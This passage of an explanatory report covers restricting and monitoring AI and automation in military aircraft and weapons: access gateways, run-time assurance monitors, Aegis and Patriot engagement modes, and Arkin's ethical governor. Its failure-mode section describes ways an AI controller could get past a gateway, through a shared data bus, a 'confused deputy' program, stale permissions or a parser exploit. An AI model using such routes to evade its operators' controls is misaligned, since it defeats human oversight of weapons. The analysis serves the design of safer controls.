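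A later DARPA-funded project came closer to the problem of restricting an AI. The seL4 Foundation's *Mission System Demo on seL4* describes running RapidEdge, a program that coordinates several drones, in a virtual machine on seL4. The team did not modify RapidEdge, and the system around it controlled all its inputs and outputs. RapidEdge completed a surveillance mission in a simulation that included real hardware. This suggests that engineers can put a gateway around mission autonomy software they did not write, which matters because air forces buy much of that software from contractors.

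### Aircraft flying now

The US Air Force now buys mission autonomy software separately from the aircraft that will carry it. Its Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) sets the interfaces between the two. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* reports that suppliers of autonomy software work from a common development kit and that the aircraft makers integrate their software. The Air Force has used the architecture on two uncrewed fighters, General Atomics' YFQ-42 and Anduril's YFQ-44. In February 2026, Collins Aerospace's Sidekick software flew a YFQ-42 for four hours while an operator on the ground gave it high-level commands, according to the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026).

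A standard interface is a natural place for a gateway because commands cross it in a known form, but this is an inference. The Air Force presents A-GRA mainly as a way to increase competition and speed up changes. An official told Military Embedded Systems that replacing an operator's interface used to take four months and now takes under five hours. The Lieber Institute says a Sidekick operator can intervene in real time, but it does not describe a control that blocks one subsystem while leaving the rest available.

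Another public example is VENOM, a programme that turns F-16 fighters into test aircraft for AI pilots. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI had flown one. The programme's kit connects the AI to the aircraft's flight controls and mission systems without changing the F-16's core software, and a single switch transfers control between the human and the AI. Aerospace America reports that on the first autonomous flight, a test pilot took off, handed over control and took it back to land. Because the core software is unchanged, the aircraft presumably works as it did before once the pilot takes back control.

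A single switch between human and AI control is much coarser than a separate switch for each subsystem. VENOM may have finer controls. *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (The Aviationist, 2026) quotes Lieutenant Colonel Joe Gagnon, who commanded one of the test squadrons, as saying in 2024 that the pilot would be able to "start and stop specific algorithms". He might have meant that the pilot could stop the AI from using the radar but leave it flying, or he might equally have meant that the pilot could stop one of several AI pilots under test. King's 2025 Air Force article, *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations*, mentions only starting and stopping "the autonomy" as a whole.

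King also describes tests that engineers planned to run in an F-16 simulator before the first flight, to confirm that the AI could not break the aircraft, injure the pilot or exceed the flight limits, "regardless of the commands given to it". The engineers were applying the principle of the outside check to flying itself. King's article predates the tests, and DARPA's announcement gives no results from them.

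The public evidence for fine-grained switching is patchy. DARPA has documented a switch that gives an AI control of an F-16 and takes it back. Roper's account is evidence of choosing one subsystem for one flight, and the work on Little Bird documents different authority for different commands from ground stations. But none of these accounts describes a pilot taking one subsystem away from an AI in mid-flight and leaving it the others, which is what "breaker box" suggests. Gagnon's single-sentence remark comes closest.

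### Does restriction make an AI less useful?

Roper's bargain assumes that a restricted AI is still worth having, and a test in office software provides some evidence for this. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (Sohail and Haider, 2026) tested a language model in a customer-management application, where the model could create clients, write invoices and assign tasks. It had no direct access to the database. It could only propose typed actions, which resemble forms with fixed fields, and the application carried them out. The model completed 23 of 25 tasks with every check on and made no unsafe change. When three checks were turned off, it completed 17 and twice put information in the wrong customer's records.

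Both versions used the same typed actions, so even the looser one restricted the AI. The looser version lacked a filter that hid forbidden actions from the model, a check on the contents of each form, and a pause for the user to approve sensitive tasks. The application's own authorisation still stopped three forbidden requests. It did not stop the two wrong changes, because the user had permission to edit those records and the forms were valid. A gateway on an aircraft would likewise pass a valid command to point the radar at the wrong valley.

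Sohail and Haider credit much of the improvement to more informative refusals. When a user asked for a new client without giving contact details, the fully checked version received a list of the missing fields and asked the user for them. The looser version received only "Failed to create client" and guessed until its third attempt succeeded. But people also stepped in on 8 of the fully checked version's 25 tasks, for example to approve a plan or choose the right customer, and on none of the looser version's. The experiment can't separate the effect of the restrictions from the effect of that help.

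The experiment was also very small. Each version attempted each task once, using one inexpensive model, GPT-4o-mini. Sohail and Haider were also testing their own system, on tasks that they had mostly designed to provoke failures. If the 50 attempts are treated as independent, Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.07, so the difference in completed tasks could be due to chance. Sohail and Haider argue that repeating the tests adds little for checks written in ordinary code, which work the same way every time. That is fair for the permission filter, which caught all three forbidden requests, but less so for the detection of ambiguous names, which depended partly on the model and worked in three cases out of four.

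The differences between the study's office setting and a military aircraft matter more than the sample size. Nobody was trying to deceive the model, and an office worker can take a minute to answer a question that a pilot under missile attack has no time to read. The benefit of telling an AI why its command failed is the finding most likely to apply to aircraft.

### How blocking fails

Subsystems often share a data bus, a common line that carries messages between devices. If the AI's computer and the jammer are on the same bus, and the jammer executes any well-formed command, the AI can bypass the gateway. Before they used the helicopter, HACMS engineers faced this problem on a small quadcopter with a bus between its two computers. They allowed only the encryption component to use the software that wrote to the bus, so every command to the flight computer had to pass through that component.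 Designers could also make the jammer reject any command without the gateway's signature. Some devices can write directly to a computer's memory, and Klein and colleagues note that a hardware unit can confine these devices to their own part of the memory.

Even if every message goes through the gateway, the AI may be able to trigger a blocked subsystem through a permitted service. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. Suppose the AI may not use the jammer but may report threats to a self-protection program, which jams any radar that has locked on to the aircraft. If the AI reports a lock, correctly or not, the jamming starts. The gateway has passed a permitted report, and the jammer has received its command from an authorized program. The same problem can occur within one subsystem, since some modern radars can also transmit jamming signals.

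One remedy is to attach the original sender's identity to every request, so that the self-protection program can reject jamming requests based only on the AI's reports. Engineers can also look for such routes before a flight. Cofer and colleagues used a tool that traces how messages move through a design to check that only properly decrypted commands reach the components that execute them. A similar search could list every path from the AI to the jammer, including those through other programs. People would still have to decide whether the self-protection program should act on the AI's reports.

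Permissions can also go out of date. If the gateway keeps a copy of the table and refreshes it every two seconds, the AI may be able to use the jammer for almost two seconds after the pilot turns off its access. Early versions of Sohail and Haider's software worked out a user's permissions once, at the start of a session, and missed later changes. Later versions update the permissions whenever they change and check them again just before each action. On an aircraft, that might not be enough, because blocking new commands does not end jamming that has already begun. The gateway would also have to command the jammer to stop.

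The gateway is an attractive target because it has access to everything the AI does not. It also has to read messages from an untrusted program, using code called a parser. DARPA's 2025 document attributes roughly 80% of the software vulnerabilities in a widely used public catalogue to parsing. A malformed radar command could exploit a flaw in the parser to take over the gateway, and with it the jammer. Short, fixed message formats and a small, verified parser make this much less likely.

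Verification does not protect the gateway from a wrong table or an impostor. If an attacker uses the pilot's identity to turn the jammer on, even a perfect gateway will pass the AI's next jamming command. The HACMS team assumed that an authorised user may issue any command, including one that destroys the aircraft. Cofer and colleagues concede that no straightforward defence exists against someone who takes over that user's identity.

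## Bounding the behaviour of a function that stays on

An access gateway can block a command, but many dangerous commands are ordinary ones given at the wrong moment. Lowering an aircraft's nose, for example, is harmless at 5,000 metres but may be fatal at 500. Engineers use run-time assurance to keep the aircraft above a set altitude while an AI controls its flight path. In run-time assurance, a monitor checks a controller as it runs and overrides it when it is about to cross a set bound.

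Testing the AI controller beforehand could hardly replace a run-time monitor. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives commercial aviation's threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure as one in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate by flying alone, with 95% confidence, would take about three billion hours without a failure, and engineers would have to start again whenever they retrained the AI. They can verify a monitor once, because its guarantee does not depend on how the controller works. The paper adds that engineers still need some confidence in the controller itself, even with a monitor.

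### An altitude floor, step by step

Suppose the operator of the invented aircraft sets a floor of 1,500 metres. The AI, as the untrusted controller, proposes each command. A monitor reads the aircraft's altitude and speed and predicts whether a backup behaviour could still keep it above the floor. The backup is to roll the wings level and pull up, a simple manoeuvre that engineers have tested. A switching rule determines when the backup takes over and when the AI gets control back.

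The AI is now descending at 150 m/s. The backup can reduce the rate of descent by 30 m/s every second, which takes a pull of about 4 g. If v is the rate of descent and a is the deceleration, the height lost in stopping the descent is

v² / 2a = 150² / (2 × 30) = 375 m

If half a second passes between the monitor's decision and the start of the pull, the aircraft loses another 75 m. The monitor must therefore act by 1,500 + 375 + 75 = 1,950 m.

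At 1,800 m the aircraft would still be above the floor but could no longer avoid going through it. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues distinguish the "constraint set", every state that obeys the limit now, from the "safe set", the states from which the system can keep obeying it. A car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set but not the safe set. A gateway that only compared the altitude with the floor would act too late.

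The trigger height also rises with the rate of descent, from 1,631 m at 75 m/s to 3,150 m at 300 m/s, because the stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. The height is accurate only if the inputs to the calculation are accurate. If damage or a heavy load cut the deceleration to 20 m/s², an aircraft that started its recovery at 1,950 m would sink to about 1,310 m. Engineers can add a margin for such errors, but a larger margin leaves the AI less airspace.

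### Simplex

The classic design of this kind is Simplex, which pairs an unverified high-performance controller with a simple verified one and uses a decision module to switch between them. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates the design to about twenty years earlier. Simplex was later used to restrain neural networks, but according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to let engineers try out new controllers and update software on running safety-critical systems.

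The decision module has to allow for the time between its checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method of doing this, which shrinks the set of recoverable states by a margin based on how fast the state can change and how long each time step lasts. A monitor that checked the invented aircraft ten times a second would need at least 15 m of extra altitude, because the aircraft falls that far between checks.

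If the backup returns control to the AI as soon as the aircraft is safe, and the AI still has a reason to dive, control may pass back and forth several times a second. A "latched" design avoids this by leaving the backup in charge until the aircraft meets some further condition, such as climbing to 2,000 m, but the AI then goes without control for longer.

Simplex protects only against faults in the untrusted controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the guarantee holds only if the monitor and the backup run in every control cycle, so a crash of the operating system they share with the AI could disable both. *S3A* (2012) describes a version that puts the monitor and backup on a separate chip.

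### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The best evidence that run-time assurance works in service is the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. Its untrusted controller is the human pilot. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* explains that the software combines the aircraft's position and performance with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts a collision, it waits until the last moment, then pulls up at 5 g. The late trigger presumably keeps it from interfering with pilots who are flying low on purpose. Pilots can also override it.

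In May 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning his F-16 at nearly 9 g. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues report that the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Lockheed Martin notes that the student regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled back harder on the stick himself.

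Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in late 2014. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*, which covers the company's December 2026 announcement, reports the same figures as minimums. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, which may be an older count. The laboratory also claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of the crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground, the cause of 75% of F-16 fatalities. The 98% figure is an estimate, and calculating a success rate from service would require the number of crashes the system failed to prevent. Neither Lockheed Martin's summary nor the laboratory's gives that number or the frequency of unnecessary pull-ups.

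Still, a dozen recovered aircraft is a strong record for a system with one bound and one manoeuvre. The US Navy is about to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. Taiwanese lawmakers pressed for faster installation after an F-16V without it disappeared at sea in January 2026. Auto GCAS might not have saved that pilot, because Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026) reports that a computer failure may have caused the crash.

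### The ASTM standard

The standards body ASTM turned the general design into a standard, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, which uses ground-collision avoidance as a worked example. It calls the untrusted controller the "complex function" and the backup the "recovery function". A safety monitor and a switch sit between them. The standard also requires an "input manager", which checks incoming data for errors and inconsistencies before the monitor uses it. Every part except the complex function must meet the level of assurance required by a safety assessment.

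F3269 separates the bound, which the aircraft must never cross, from the trigger threshold, at which the monitor intervenes. Crossing the bound counts as a failure of the whole system. For the invented aircraft, the bound is 1,500 m and the threshold is 1,950 m at the current rate of descent. Designers determine both, although either may vary during flight. If an operator can choose the floor, the designers must therefore have planned for and verified the range of choices, which matters for limits changed in flight.

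The standard allows a human to act as the recovery function, but a human needs more time. If a pilot took five seconds to notice an alarm and start the pull, the aircraft would lose 750 m before slowing down, instead of 75 m, so the monitor would have to act at 2,625 m.

It also allows several run-time assurance systems on one aircraft, provided that they do not compete to control the same output. An altitude monitor and a separate geofence monitor (a geofence is a boundary drawn on the map) could conflict, because both would need the flight controls and one might command a climb while the other commanded a turn.

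F3269 is mainly for civil drones, and following it does not make a military aircraft airworthy. ASTM noted in 2021 that no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial drones with such functions.

### Blending instead of switching

A sudden switch to a backup is tolerable when it prevents a crash into a mountain, but it works poorly when a pilot or an AI needs to fly along the edge of an area for several minutes. Researchers have therefore looked for gentler interventions.

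One family of methods uses control barrier functions, which restrict how fast a system may approach a limit. If h is the margin to the limit, the rule is

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes and α is a function that rises with h and is zero when h is zero. If α(h) = 0.1h, with distances in metres and time in seconds, an aircraft 1,000 m above its floor may descend at 100 m/s, and one 100 m above it at only 10 m/s. A "safety filter" then selects the permitted command closest to the one that the controller wanted. Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, used such a filter to keep a simulated aircraft away from both another aircraft and a geofence. Their formal guarantee did not cover limits on how hard the aircraft can manoeuvre. Without those limits, a filter may command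 a turn that no aircraft could make.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes Guardrails, a system that bounds an aircraft's behaviour. It predicts the result of a backup manoeuvre that the aircraft can fly, then mixes the backup with the command from the pilot or AI.

Let x be the state of the aircraft. In their model it consists of eight numbers: roll, pitch and heading, position north and east, altitude, roll rate, and load factor (the g-force along the pilot's spine). The safety function h(x) is zero or more when the aircraft is within its limits and negative when it is outside them. For an altitude floor,

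h(x) = H − H_min

where H is the altitude and H_min is the floor. If several limits apply, h(x) is the smallest of the separate margins. This lets a single system enforce them all, so no two monitors compete for the controls.

The next step is the prediction. Let φ_b(t, x) be the state that the aircraft would reach t seconds after starting the backup from state x, and let T be how many seconds ahead the system looks. A second function, h_b, is zero or more when the aircraft has completed the backup and can safely remain in the resulting condition. The margin that matters is

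h_I(x) = min{ h_b(φ_b(T, x)), min over 0 ≤ t ≤ T of h(φ_b(t, x)) }

The first term checks that the backup manoeuvre ends somewhere safe. The second is the smallest margin to any limit during the manoeuvre. If h_I(x) is zero or more, the backup still works. Leaving aside the end condition, h_I for the invented aircraft at 150 m/s is its altitude minus 1,950 m.

Guardrails converts this margin into a blending factor, λ, between 0 and 1:

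λ = e^(−β · max{0, h_I(x)})

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, and β is a positive number that sets how close to the limit the system begins to intervene noticeably. The command sent to the aircraft is

u = (1 − λ) k_d + λ k_b

where k_d is the command that the pilot or AI wants and k_b is the backup's command. In the flight tests, each command consisted of a roll rate and a load factor.

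Suppose β is 0.01 per metre and the speed is 150 m/s. The AI commands 1 g, which would continue the descent, and the backup commands 4 g. The result depends on altitude as follows.

| Altitude | Margin h_I | λ | Load factor sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,450 m | 500 m | 0.01 | 1.0 g |
| 2,250 m | 300 m | 0.05 | 1.1 g |
| 2,050 m | 100 m | 0.37 | 2.1 g |
| 1,950 m | 0 m | 1 | 4.0 g |

A real descent would probably not reach the last row at 150 m/s, because the aircraft would already have been slowing down.

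The proof that the blend is safe depends on the backup flying the aircraft alone at the edge, where h_I falls to zero and λ is 1. By construction, the backup keeps the aircraft within the limits, but the proof applies only to the model. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) still counts blending designs as hard to certify formally. It also reports that safety filters tend to chatter, and it returns to Simplex for computers with little spare processing power.

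### The X-62A tests

Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails with the US Air Force Test Pilot School between 9 and 20 September 2024. They used the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 modified to test experimental flight software, and completed 14 test points over five flights. A human pilot supplied every command that Guardrails supervised. The backup manoeuvre was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, in whichever direction was shorter.

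The pilots tried to break the limits. In the altitude test, the pilot tried to push through the 18,700-foot floor and the 22,700-foot ceiling in turn. λ stayed below 1, so he always kept some control, and λ dropped quickly when he steered away. In a geofence test, the aircraft flew straight at the boundary until Guardrails banked it onto a parallel course. The pilot then tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards the fence, but λ was close to 1 and the inputs had little effect. The last test combined a geofence, an altitude floor and load-factor limits, and the pilot spent ten minutes repeatedly trying to break them.

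The aircraft never crossed an altitude limit or a geofence, but it exceeded its load-factor limits by fractions of a g. For these limits, Guardrails only capped the command, and the aircraft's response overshot the command because its controls behave in a more complicated way than the model assumed. The overshoot was harmless, but it shows how a guarantee can fail when the aircraft differs from its model. Singletary and colleagues suggest a larger margin or a better model.

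The model treats the aircraft as a single point, ignores wind, and assumes that the nose points exactly where the aircraft is going. Some tests involved rapid losses of speed, which Guardrails did not control. Near the altitude limits, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. A steeper blending function would have reduced the bobbing, but the team preferred to leave the pilot more authority. Guardrails also intervened earlier than necessary above the floor, which took usable airspace away from the pilot.

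Limits also affect each other. A lower load-factor limit makes level turns wider. At 200 m/s, an aircraft flying straight at a geofence needs about 1.1 km to turn parallel to it at 4 g and about 2.4 km at 2 g, ignoring the time it takes to roll. An operator who lowers the load-factor limit to protect a passenger would also make Guardrails turn away from the fence much sooner.

In principle, very little would change with an AI at the controls, because the method never uses information about who or what produced k_d. But the proof assumes that the supervised commands do not jump when the state changes slightly, an assumption an AI may not meet. An AI may also change its commands much faster than a human can, and the model is weakest for fast responses. AI has flown the X-62A in other tests. El Cronista's *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI* reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts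 over eight flights in April 2026, but does not mention Guardrails. In *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026), a safety filter supervised a partly learned controller, but only on a computer model of an F-18.

The tests are therefore good evidence that blending can keep a fast jet within altitude and area limits even when a determined human tries to break them. They come from the system's developers, and Singletary heads 3Laws, a company that works on this kind of safety technology.

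### What can go wrong around the monitor

Two years before those flights, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) examined a hypothetical test in which a neural network would fly a wingman into formation with a crewed aircraft. A run-time assurance filter would prevent collisions and keep the wingman inside a geofence. The filter would be backed up by the test aircraft's own safety trips, which switch off an experiment when quantities such as airspeed leave a narrow range, and by a safety pilot.

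Their method is to examine each signal between the parts of the system and work out what would happen if it were wrong, missing, mistimed or of the wrong duration. Several of the problems they found have nothing to do with the neural network. Someone could enter a new geofence so close to the aircraft that no turn would avoid it, so the interface should check the entry before passing it to the monitor. If the monitor fails, it must send an error signal that automatically gives the safety pilot control. Designers also have to decide how many missed dangers and needless interventions they will accept, since reducing one usually increases the other.

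The analysis also covers "soft" constraints, such as keeping the lead aircraft in sight and staying out of its jet wash. Briefly passing through jet wash may be harmless, but loitering in it can damage the aircraft or cause a loss of control. The designers would use these constraints to train the network, but the monitor would not enforce them. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues therefore require that the safety pilot be told which constraints the monitor leaves out, because a pilot who sees "monitor active" on a display might assume that it enforces all of them.

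This was an analysis of a plan for flights in daylight and good weather with no enemy, and it relied on the safety pilot as the last layer of protection. The Aviationist reports that the VENOM F-16s also fly with a human on the loop. An uncrewed combat aircraft has nobody aboard to take over when the monitor fails.

### What can be written as a boundary

Altitude, area, acceleration and separation suit run-time assurance because each can be written as an inequality in quantities that instruments measure. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues give the example of two aircraft at the same altitude that must stay 30 m apart. If their positions are (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), the limit is

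√((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²) − 30 ≥ 0

The measurement must also be trustworthy. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues list loss of GPS among the conditions that could lead to a collision or take an aircraft out of its airspace, and an enemy can cause that loss deliberately.

The same approach could work for subsystems other than the flight controls. An operator might require that every part of the search area be searched at least once every 60 seconds. If sweeping a valley took 8 seconds, the monitor would take over the radar and sweep it once 52 seconds had passed since the last search. This would reduce the AI's ability to influence the pilot by looking mostly in one place. It would not ensure that the AI searches well, because what counts as searching well depends on the mission and has no agreed measure.

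The limit "do not attack civilians" has a good backup behaviour, which is to hold fire, but no sensor detects whether a person is a civilian, because that depends on the person's role and conduct. Engineers could train a program to estimate the probability that someone is a combatant and have the monitor block any attack when the estimate is below 95%. The monitor would then enforce a limit on the estimate, which may be wrong for the same reasons that the AI is wrong. F3269 does not allow a monitor to use unverified data directly. An input manager can check an altitude by comparing a barometer with GPS, but it has no second instrument to check whether someone is a civilian.

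Designers can enforce limits on targets only through properties that a sensor can measure, such as location or speed. For example, they can bar the AI from attacking inside a circle around a hospital. This limit protects everyone in the circle, including any fighters, but not civilians outside it.

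## Selectable modes in weapon systems

Crews of air-defence weapons set limits on speed, location and identity long before machine learning. In 1983, the US Navy first fielded Aegis, a combat system now on more than eighty of its warships. The Army followed in 1984 with Patriot, which defends an area on land against aircraft and missiles. Both systems apply rules that people wrote and let the crew choose how much the computer does before launch. Aegis crews also write the conditions under which the computer may fire. Patriot crews could not do that in 2003, when they shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq.

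### Aegis and its doctrine statements

Aegis connects a ship's radar to its weapons through a computer called Command and Decision. *Army of None* (Scharre, 2018) describes four settings for engaging a track, an object that the radar is following. In Manual, sailors work through the engagement themselves. In Semi-Auto, the computer prepares part of the firing solution, and an operator decides whether to fire. Auto SM automates more of the preparation, but a person must still act before the missile launches. These three settings keep a human in the loop. Auto-Special puts the human on the loop, meaning that Aegis fires at any track that meets set conditions unless a person intervenes.

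The conditions come from doctrine statements. The Navy training text *Fire Control Systems* says that these "define automatic actions for targets meeting specific conditions". Each statement applies to one class of tracks, so a captain can use Auto SM against aircraft and Auto-Special against cruise missiles at the same time. Together, the statements resemble the permission table for the invented aircraft, but with rows for kinds of target instead of functions.

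The officers and senior sailors who work on Aegis start writing the statements months before a deployment, using intelligence about the region, and the captain approves them. Only the captain can activate a statement or give the officer running the battle written authority to do so. Captain Pete Galluch, who commanded the Navy's Aegis training centre, told Scharre that activation takes seconds and that he was comfortable sailing in the Gulf for months with no statement active.

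### One statement and two tracks

Such a statement uses fairly ordinary factors. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for combat-system manuals, lists a track's position relative to the defended zone, identity, course, speed and altitude among the factors in threat evaluation. A hypothetical statement might activate Auto-Special for any track that meets all the conditions below. Track A is an anti-ship missile, and track B is a friendly fighter returning at low altitude.

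| Condition | Required | Track A | Track B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Over 250 m/s | 280 m/s | 270 m/s |
| Altitude | Below 100 m | 10 m | 80 m |
| Range | Under 25 km and closing | 22 km, closing | 20 km, closing |
| Identity | No friendly or civilian reply | No reply | Friendly reply |
| Result | | Aegis fires | Aegis holds fire |

Only the fighter's transponder reply protects it. If the transponder fails, track B meets every condition and Aegis fires at it. The crew could lower the altitude limit to 50 m, which would protect the fighter even if its transponder failed, but then Aegis would not fire automatically at a missile approaching at an altitude of 60 m.

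A missile at 280 m/s covers 25 km in about 90 seconds. In a simulator, Scharre timed a manual shot at under a minute. Semi-Auto cut that time by more than half, and Auto-Special took only a few seconds. Galluch thought manual control worked well against one or two missiles. If several arrive from different directions, a watch of ten or twelve people who are also directing helicopters and fighting patrol boats could miss one. Crews therefore prepare a package of statements that they can activate with one button during such an attack.

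Aegis also has a physical interlock, the Fire Inhibit Switch. Unless someone inserts a key and turns the switch from red to green, no voltage can reach the weapons, whatever the software commands. On arriving in a region, crews activate their statements with the switch on red and watch whether any local traffic would have triggered a launch. This tests a limit against real conditions safely and with little effort, though it can reveal only the false matches that occur during the test.

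In Scharre's demonstration, the officer with the key left it on red after the crew had activated Auto-Special. He turned it to green for the shot and back to red as soon as the missile launched. The crew then fired again and destroyed the simulated missile in flight.

### Patriot and the shootings of 2003

Patriot had two main modes: semi-automatic, in which an operator had to approve each engagement, and automatic, in which the system fired unless an operator stopped it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who began working on Patriot for the Army in the late 1970s, calls the automatic mode "mostly an all-or-none operating mode". He writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that it gave crews few points at which they could influence the computer's choices. When the Army first fielded Patriot, its guidance was not to use the automatic mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War because crews had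 too little time to engage ballistic missiles manually.

On 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The UK Ministry of Defence's accident summary reports that the aircraft did not reply to an identity check, its radar track met all the classification criteria, and the Patriot crew followed the rules for self-defence. FlightGlobal (2004) says the battery was in "autonomous mode" but links this to its communications equipment, so the phrase probably means that the battery was working independently of its headquarters. Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (CNAS, 2016) reports that a human operator approved the shot.

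The crew could have refused approval, but FlightGlobal reports that they had less than a minute to decide while monitoring up to 50 tracks. They could not change the classification criteria, which programmers had based on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. In May 2004, Ivor Caplin, a British defence minister, told Parliament that these wide criteria had contributed to the accident, along with the failure of the Tornado's transponder and weak rules of engagement. The British board of inquiry wanted criteria "much tauter, based on the known threat from Iraq", according to a passage that members of a pilots' forum reproduced under the title *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)*. An Aegis crew could have made that change itself, because it writes its doctrine statements for the region it is about to enter.

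After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had the batteries keep their launchers on standby, which should have given people a chance to check again before any launch. On 2 April, interference between radars produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready". The effect of that order depended on a different setting.

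| Mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | Launch after approval |
| Automatic | No launch | Launch unless somebody stops it |

The director wanted to prepare for an engagement, but he either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and one fired at once. Hawley believes that the interceptor's own seeker searched for a ballistic missile, found none, and locked on to a nearby US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot died.

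Patriot's standby setting worked much like the Fire Inhibit Switch, since turning the key to green with Auto-Special active also amounts to an order to fire. In Scharre's demonstration, everyone in the room knew which doctrine was active. But on Patriot, the person who released the launchers was at a different post from the crews whose mode determined what would happen next, so two settings that were each easy to understand became dangerous in combination.

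### What the investigators concluded

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. The board blamed the shootings on an identification system that "performed very poorly", weak data-sharing between air-defence systems, and an operating protocol poorly suited to the war. The protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust it. That would suit a heavy missile attack, but coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile engaged.

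Two mistakes in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, which sounds like a low error rate. Yet the same two mistakes made up 18% of Patriot's engagements, because there were so few missiles to shoot at. (Sorties are a rough measure, since some aircraft passed several batteries and others passed none.)

The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. Hawley agrees that the automatic mode was unsuitable for crowded airspace, and he had warned the Army about it in 1992. He is much less confident that more oversight would work. He thinks people are poor at watching an automated system for hours and then intervening correctly, and that a crew without enough training leaves the system fully automatic in practice. The Tornado incident supports his view, because the system required human approval and the operator gave it.

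After the second shooting, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, imposed a blunter limit by withdrawing the batteries' authority to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to request approval. No more missiles came, so nobody learned how the restriction would have affected the defence against them.

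### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed a limit between an autonomous weapon's decision to fire and the weapon itself. In *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009) encode the laws of war and a mission's rules of engagement as a set of constraints. Each constraint has a logical form that software can evaluate, a description in words for the operator, and a flag that makes it active or inactive. People can use the flags to select the rules that matter for a particular mission.

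As Arkin explained to Communications of the ACM, the governor looks for an obligation to engage, which must come from a human, and for any active prohibition. In symbols, if O is the set of active obligations and P the set of active prohibitions, the weapon may fire only if

(some o in O applies) and (no p in P applies)

Suppose a commander has ordered an attack on a vehicle and has activated a prohibition on firing within 500 m of a hospital. If the vehicle is 800 m from the hospital, the shot passes both parts of the test. At 300 m, the governor suppresses the shot. The robot must also hold fire on any second vehicle that no order covers, even in open desert, as under the "tyranny" default in KAoS.

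A second component, the responsibility advisor, lets the operator override the governor. A negative override stops a shot, and Arkin compares it to a big red button for "don't shoot". A positive override allows a shot that the governor has blocked. Before a positive override, the advisor shows the operator which constraints the shot may violate. The operator must accept responsibility, and the system keeps a record. The record could help an investigator, but it does not protect people in the target area. A positive override turns a binding limit into a warning. The Fire Inhibit Switch has no positive override, since turning the key can permit a shot but cannot override Aegis's doctrine.

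Arkin's group built a prototype of the governor and demonstrated it in simulation. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) also describes a prototype of the advisor that covered authorisation before a mission, but the override interface was still a concept. This work shows that software can apply such rules to a description of a scene and block a shot, but not that a robot in combat could produce an accurate description. A governor that receives the wrong location for the hospital will apply its rule to the wrong place. Arkin later told Weng in a Robohub interview that his group was adapting the governor for health care.

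### Type, area, duration and number

Doctrine statements and the governor mostly limit what a weapon may attack. An operator can also limit where it may attack, for how long, and how many times.

| Limit | What the software needs to know | A way it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | What the object is, or how it moves | A friendly aircraft resembles a missile |
| Area | Where the weapon and the target are | An enemy jams or falsifies GPS |
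| Duration | The time | Permission expires during an attack |
| Number of engagements | How many times it has fired | Decoys use up the allowance |

Of the four limits, only the one on target type distinguishes a missile from an airliner, but it also requires the most difficult judgement. The other three are cruder and easier to enforce. For example, a clock and a counter can enforce limits on time and number even when the computer has misidentified everything on the screen.

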